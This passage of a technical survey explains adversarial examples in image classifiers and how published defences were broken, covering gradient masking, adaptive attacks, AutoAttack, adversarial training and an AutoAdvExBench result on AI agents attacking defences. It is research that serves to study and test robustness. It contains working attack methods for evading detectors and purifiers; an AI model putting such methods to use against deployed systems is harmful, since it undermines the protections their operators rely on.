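L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, while the second keeps the other networks predicting y. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

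| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: answers with the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: answers with the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With the new attack, the classifier learned to recognise the visible object and give the shifted label. The perturbations fooled the original network almost every time but taught the classifier nothing useful about the true classes. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either shared features or flaws of a single network, and ordinary PGD tends to find the shared features.

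Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist an L-infinity perturbation of 0.9 on these images, whose pixels are on a scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation of only 0.01 changed the predictions of a ResNet18 on almost every test image after it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The network was robust after one pass through the data. As with Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, the vulnerability came from overfitting.

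Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that models learned nothing useful from training on the examples that failed to transfer, which strengthens the proposed link between transfer and shared features.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more networks with the same design as the attacked one and measured how far a perturbation shifted their average output. They then divided this shift by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class, and a value near 0 means that it exploits a flaw in one network. On CIFAR-10, very small perturbations often exploited individual flaws, while larger ones mostly altered shared features.

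This measure identifies shared features by transfer, so it cannot also prove that shared features cause transfer. A separate test gives the measure some support. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, compared with 3.9% of examples built not to transfer. Of the latter, 85.7% returned to the correct label.

### Whether fragile features help outside supervised learning

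A feature that helps a network predict labels may be useless for other kinds of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make one image set containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by supervised classification and by three methods that use no labels: matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal outputs, then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained when the network was trained on natural images.

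On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues called the non-robust features shortcuts because they worked well only in supervised training. This is evidence against the idea that these features are general properties of images that any good learner would pick up, but it does not refute the 2019 definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label.

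Adversarial examples transferred easily between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. An attacker's substitute model may therefore need to match the target's training method more than its architecture.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These features predict the class but are easy to alter.

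### Superposition

A feature's fragility may also depend on how a network stores it. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap.

Suppose a network must report which of four inputs is largest but has only two internal dimensions. It can represent inputs 1 and 3 as opposite directions on one axis, and inputs 2 and 4 as opposite directions on the other. Its four scores are then

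x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁, x₄ − x₂

This works well if most inputs are usually zero. For the input (1.0, 0.8, 0, 0), the first two scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the network correctly classifies it as 1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.07 chooses (0.93, 0.87, 0.07, 0). The first value is still the largest, but the third input lowers the first score by 0.07. The first two scores are now 0.86 and 0.87, so the network classifies the input as 2. With four internal dimensions, the scores would have been 0.93 and 0.87, and the classification would have stayed correct.

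Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger networks of this type. They derived the best L2 perturbation from the arrangement of the internal directions. PGD found perturbations whose cosine similarity to the derived one was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

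Two networks have the same best perturbation if their internal arrangements differ only by a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues used this to control transfer by varying the training data, which in their setting determine the arrangement and therefore the transfer rate. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlation forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred.

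The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack changed the other classes' scores. With two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on unperturbed images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Superposition in that layer therefore cannot be the main cause of adversarial examples in the ten-dimensional case. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

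Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers of ResNet18, using a second network to separate the overlapping features. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage, as expected under superposition. One-step examples activated only 2% more, so a large increase may be typical of stronger attacks rather than of adversarial examples in general. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that superposition could explain the results of the relabelling experiment, if perturbations work by activating combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

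### Perturbing pixels and perturbing internal values

Recent experiments on image classifiers suggest that attacks transfer because networks respond similarly to pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares ordinary pixel attacks with attacks that directly alter a network's internal values. Both kinds harmed the network they were computed on, but only the pixel attacks clearly transferred to others. Computing the internal attack on several networks at once did not seem to help. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because networks have not yet diverged much there.

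Geometry offers an explanation. If two networks use unrelated internal coordinates, a helpful direction in one is effectively a random direction in the other. In H dimensions, the probability that two random directions have a cosine similarity of at least t, in either sense, is at most

2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For H = 1,000 and t = 0.2, this is about four in a billion. A pixel perturbation avoids the problem because each network maps it into its own coordinates. Consistent with this, Stevinson and colleagues found that rotating a network's internal arrangement leaves the best input perturbation unchanged.

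## Why most proposed defences failed

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial examples, and most of those that other researchers examined closely failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Many of these relied on gradient masking, which makes the input gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

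### A rounding step that hides an adversarial example

A simple classifier might take two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and answer A if their sum is above 1.15 and B otherwise. The input (0.62, 0.62) has a sum of 1.24, so the classifier answers A. If an attacker lowers both values by 0.08, the input becomes (0.54, 0.54), the sum falls to 1.08, and the answer changes to B.

Suppose a defence now rounds each value to the nearest tenth before classification, to remove small perturbations. The original input becomes (0.6, 0.6), and the answer is still A. A very small change to either value leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An evaluator who relied on PGD from this point would call the classifier robust. But (0.54, 0.54) rounds to (0.5, 0.5), which sums to 1.0, and the answer is still B. The defence even makes the classifier slightly easier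 to fool, because lowering just one value to 0.54 is now enough.

The attacker can get around this with a differentiable stand-in. The program runs the input through the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if rounding left every value unchanged. This is roughly right because rounding moves a value by at most 0.05. The gradient of the sum is then (1, 1), so the attacker lowers both values and finds the adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The method worked far less well, or not at all, when the stand-in was also used in the forward calculation.

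The evaluator uses the stand-in only to choose how to alter the image, then runs the altered image through the complete, unmodified defence and counts a success only if the answer is wrong. Every counted success is therefore a real failure of the defence, though a poor stand-in can make an attack fail.

### Kinds of masking and their warning signs

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gradient masking. Shattered gradients come from steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors. Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs many network evaluations in sequence, because the derivative of the whole chain is a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or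 grow enormously.

Against a randomised defence, the attacker uses expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. This is a fair test because the attacker needs to know only how the defence makes its random choices, not what the next choice will be. If the defence runs a long chain of evaluations, the attacker can compute the gradient through a stand-in for the chain, or avoid differentiating through the chain by searching only among inputs that it leaves unchanged.

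Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed, although it could replace the image entirely.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
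- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defence was sound. Masking can also arise without rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in a fully differentiable network, caused by an ordinary convolutional front end.

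### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, then used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. They then ran the second network at a temperature of 1. On one network, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to a reduction in the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

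Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to the network's large logits. At a training temperature of T = 100, the network can give confident answers only if its logits are about 100 times larger than usual. The average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At a temperature of 1, logits this large make the network so confident that the gradient rounds to zero.

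They divided the logits by 100 again and made two other small changes to the attack. On MNIST, its success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed an average of 4.7% of the pixels. The same attack fooled an ordinary network on only 86% of images, but they had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that defensive distillation also stopped the gradient-sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that it did so even after they rescaled the logits, and could not explain why. But their own L2 attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, distillation raised the attack's average L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60, still less than three brightness steps per value.

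### Detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew its design but not its parameters, and the third knew both.

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against the first attacker, mainly because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, which examined the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of adversarial examples and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

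Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One looked for unusual variation along directions where natural images barely vary. It worked on MNIST because pixels near the edge of the image are almost always zero, and an attack that ignores the detector makes them slightly positive. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

To attack a classifier and detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. For a classifier with N classes and logits Zᵢ, and a detector whose score D is positive when it judges an image adversarial, they added one more logit:

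Z_(N+1) = (D + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ

If the detector's output D is positive, the merged function returns the extra class; if D is negative, it returns the classifier's own answer. An attack that reaches its target class on the merged function therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector, as a real attacker would need to. Evading the detector on the inner layers raised the average L2 distance only from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes remained invisible.

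The merged function did not work against every detector. One detector ran the network repeatedly with some units switched off at random and rejected images for which the outputs varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples because its score was badly scaled for gradient descent, so Carlini and Wagner had to construct a different loss to defeat it. Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

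Combining detectors did not solve the problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combinations were not much harder to defeat than the individual detectors in them.

### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported accuracies held. The table gives results for some of the broken defences.

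| Defence | Images | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
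| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without the encoding reached almost 50% accuracy in the same tests, compared with the 30% in the second row. The designers had trained the network against an attack that masking had weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one. Their results already included one of the warning signs, since a black-box attack had reduced accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

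The designers of the random resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by averaging over a sample of the choices. They counted an attack as successful only if the network answered wrongly ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. Some of the generator's own images are adversarial examples, so a perfect search for the closest image would leave them unchanged and the classifier would misclassify them all. The real search is imperfect, and this flaw, rather than the defence's principle, disrupted the attack and limited its success to 45%.

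### Adaptive tests that were too weak

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Almost no published defences were tested this way in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these evaluations had become reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended model under attack.

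Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Others had used attacks that maximised a loss only weakly related to misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser might have found the highest loss without changing the predicted label.

A well-chosen objective can make a complicated defence simple to attack. To attack some detectors, Tramèr and colleagues altered an image until one of the network's inner layers produced nearly the same values as it did for a natural image of another class. If the later layers and the detector depend on those values, they respond to the altered image as they would to the natural one, so the attacker doesn't need to model the detector.

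One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, kept only the k largest outputs in each layer and set the others to zero. Its designers intended this to break the gradient, because a slight change in the input can alter which outputs are kept. When a loss is this hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying a black-box attack even if the attacker has the weights.

They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen.

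### What AutoAttack standardised

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a test that would at least catch common mistakes. It uses the same settings on every model, and an image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

AutoAttack's two versions of PGD choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget, which lets them explore widely. At set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and continue from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of this loss:

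−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so enlarged logits, which protected distilled networks, have no effect. The third attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's scores, so useless gradients do not hinder it.

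Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% under the version of PGD with AutoAttack's new loss. The k-winners-take-all network kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 20.4% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. When an attack without gradients is stronger than one that uses them, it is a warning sign of gradient masking.

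AutoAttack soon became the standard measure. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, because an attack tailored to the model may be stronger than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, called it a minimal test.

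Defences that do extra computation on each new image are especially likely to need a tailored attack to test them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that adjust the input or the network for each image. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed model, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

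### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the input to drown out any perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to a classifier.

DiffPure is hard to test because its output is random and the gradient has to pass through as many as several hundred denoising steps. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient from a second equation. Under their attack, the defence kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A stronger attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced this to 46.88%. *NADD* (2026) notes that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy.

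The lower figure is still close to the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and his co-authors, so the purifier seems to offer some protection. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of that protection to randomness. When the attacker knew the random draws, the diffusion model did little to remove the perturbation.

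Attacks that treat a defence as leaving the image unchanged can also give misleading results against diffusion purifiers. This approximation is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably. Attacking through the whole purifier instead takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack of this kind occupied two data-centre GPUs for two days.

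Purifiers do worse against perturbations they were not designed for. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes, and accuracy fell to 0.0% with both. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so this result does not contradict the 46.88% figure. The paper's own purifier did much better, but its designers ran the test.

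Some designers still present gradient masking as an advantage. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a defence that uses operations that stop gradients from reaching the attacker, and credits them with a significant increase in white-box robustness. But an attacker who has the code can replace those operations with differentiable approximations.

Other recent evaluations are more careful. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers for the web pages that AI agents view as images. The attack differentiates through every denoising step and averages over the noise. To check whether it had run for long enough, the researchers continued it on 20 pages, which lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points and another's by 2.5. They also raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn any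 page uniformly grey, but the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. A stronger attack must therefore exist, unless guessing without seeing the page does as well on this task.

### A multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid gradient masking. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them together at several of the network's layers, and combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. When the researchers attacked the network, the perturbations looked like the target class. This often happens with adversarially trained networks, so the resemblance suggested that the gradients were meaningful and the robustness real.

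Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss surface around an image and found it full of spikes. To test the original evaluation, they also retrained the model's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found it only 60% of the time.

CrossMax caused much of the masking. For each class it subtracts the highest scores and then uses only the third-highest across the layers, so the layer that determines the result can change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on this version and tested them on the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as they improved the attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

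| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a margin loss and more draws and steps | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Gradients that look meaningful therefore do not guarantee robustness. Attacks can also contain errors. An earlier version of this evaluation ran several attacks in succession and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total perturbation could far exceed the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues then saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

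### Testing defences with AI agents

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also get past leading black-box defences that alter a model's output scores to mislead attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) proposes a fixed distortion of the scores, which an attacker cannot average away as they could random noise. It withstood two adaptive attacks better than two older defences did, but nobody has yet published an independent test.

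Breaking a defence now usually means applying known techniques with care, so AI agents might be able to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test this. They searched 612,495 papers and found 211 diverse defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

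In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It got 31 defences to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable, but PGD worked on only 11. Another model broke 75% of the exercises. One agent wrote a stand-in gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found a way to fix it.

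*Claudini* (2026) still cited these scores as the best a year later, but the scores come from early-2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack on the benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that image classifiers should be an easy case, because the attacker can change an image only within a fixed limit and wrong labels are easy to count. Yet they consider robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that defences of language models are even harder to evaluate, because neither the permitted attacks nor a successful attack is precisely defined.

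## Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training computes adversarial examples against a network's current weights and trains the network to classify them correctly. It is the main defence of deep networks that has remained effective against adaptive attacks, although it protects only some images and training requires much more computation.

### Training on one-step examples

Szegedy and his co-authors had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their L-BFGS search was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the gradient-sign method. At each update they minimised

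½·L(x, y) + ½·L(x + ε·sign(g), y)

where g is the input gradient at the current weights. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise barely helped. The error rate was 86.2% when each pixel moved by ε in a random direction and 90.4% when it moved by a random amount of up to ε.

For logistic regression, where the gradient-sign step is exact, the step lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises

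log(1 + e^(−ys + ε‖w‖₁))

Adversarial training resembles ordinary regularisation, except that its penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, while an ordinary weight penalty remains.

The maxout network's error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.78%. But the 17.9% figure came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it does not measure robustness to stronger attacks.

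### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues described the goal without reference to a particular attack. If θ stands for the network's weights, training should find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is each image's loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can change its predicted label.

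The training program approximates the inner maximum with PGD:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Run PGD against the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute how the loss on the altered images varies with each weight.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
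5. Discard the perturbations and continue with the next batch.

In the third step, the program treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

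### How one-step training collapses

In the earlier example with two input values, a full gradient-sign step jumped over the region where the classifier was wrong. One-step training would use only the endpoint, which the classifier already labelled correctly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at large budgets learned to handle the few kinds of perturbation the one-step attack produced, but had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets the loss is closer to linear, and one step is often enough.

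In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that one-step training can also work at 8/255 if each step starts from a random point within the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
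| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Wong and his co-authors called the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting, which happens suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data.

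Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero. The training itself had produced gradient masking. The one-step attack no longer found harmful directions, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

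The collapse is hardly visible in the training loss. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from recent batches, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Pan's remedy is to test the network with PGD after each pass and return to the averaged weights if robust accuracy has dropped. Combined with a training method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, this prevented the collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It failed with plain one-step training, where the averaged weights eventually deteriorate too.

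### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the advances recorded by RobustBench for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An ordinary network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

| Year | Main change in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Separate penalty for changes in output under attack (budget 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
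| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. A defence called *MeanSparse* (2024) briefly seemed to improve on it. MeanSparse blocks small variations of a trained network's internal values around their average. Adding it to the 2024 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that used a differentiable substitute for the blocking step then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

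*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a randomised defence without adversarial training. The evaluation used AutoAttack's version for randomised models and averaged gradients over 20 random draws. The result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's figures, and earlier randomised defences have often lost much of their accuracy under attacks tailored to them.

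### How far scaling can go

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the loss under attack with

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E remains however large they become, though it falls as the synthetic images become more realistic.

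With high-quality images, the most efficient approach was to increase network size and the amount of data at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder was about one percentage point more robust with the same amount of computation.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. The record network needed just over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also applies to only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different limit.

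To find out why a limit might exist, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they got about 64% right. Assuming they would have got all the other images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Using these answers and those of GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

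With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the human figure was 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for some of the errors at 8/255, but they explain only part of the gap. The human figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network. The three participants also mislabelled some of the unaltered images, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors. The close match with the predicted limit may be a coincidence.

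The lack of a new leader in the following two years is consistent with the prediction that further scaling brings small gains.

### The cost in computation

Ordinary training computes one set of gradients per batch. Adversarial training adds another set for every attack step, although these take less compute because they don't include gradients for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each update take about nine times as much compute.

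Training Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network took 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours. Wong and colleagues reduced seven-step training to 69 minutes on a different network, mainly with general techniques such as lower-precision arithmetic and a faster learning schedule. One-step training took 12 minutes but lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. Adversarial training has therefore become practical for small networks, but the most robust networks now require far more computation because they train on hundreds of millions of images.

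### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more errors on unmodified images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which networks are compared. The leading CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's study. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the networks also differ in size and training data.

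Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d other inputs is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

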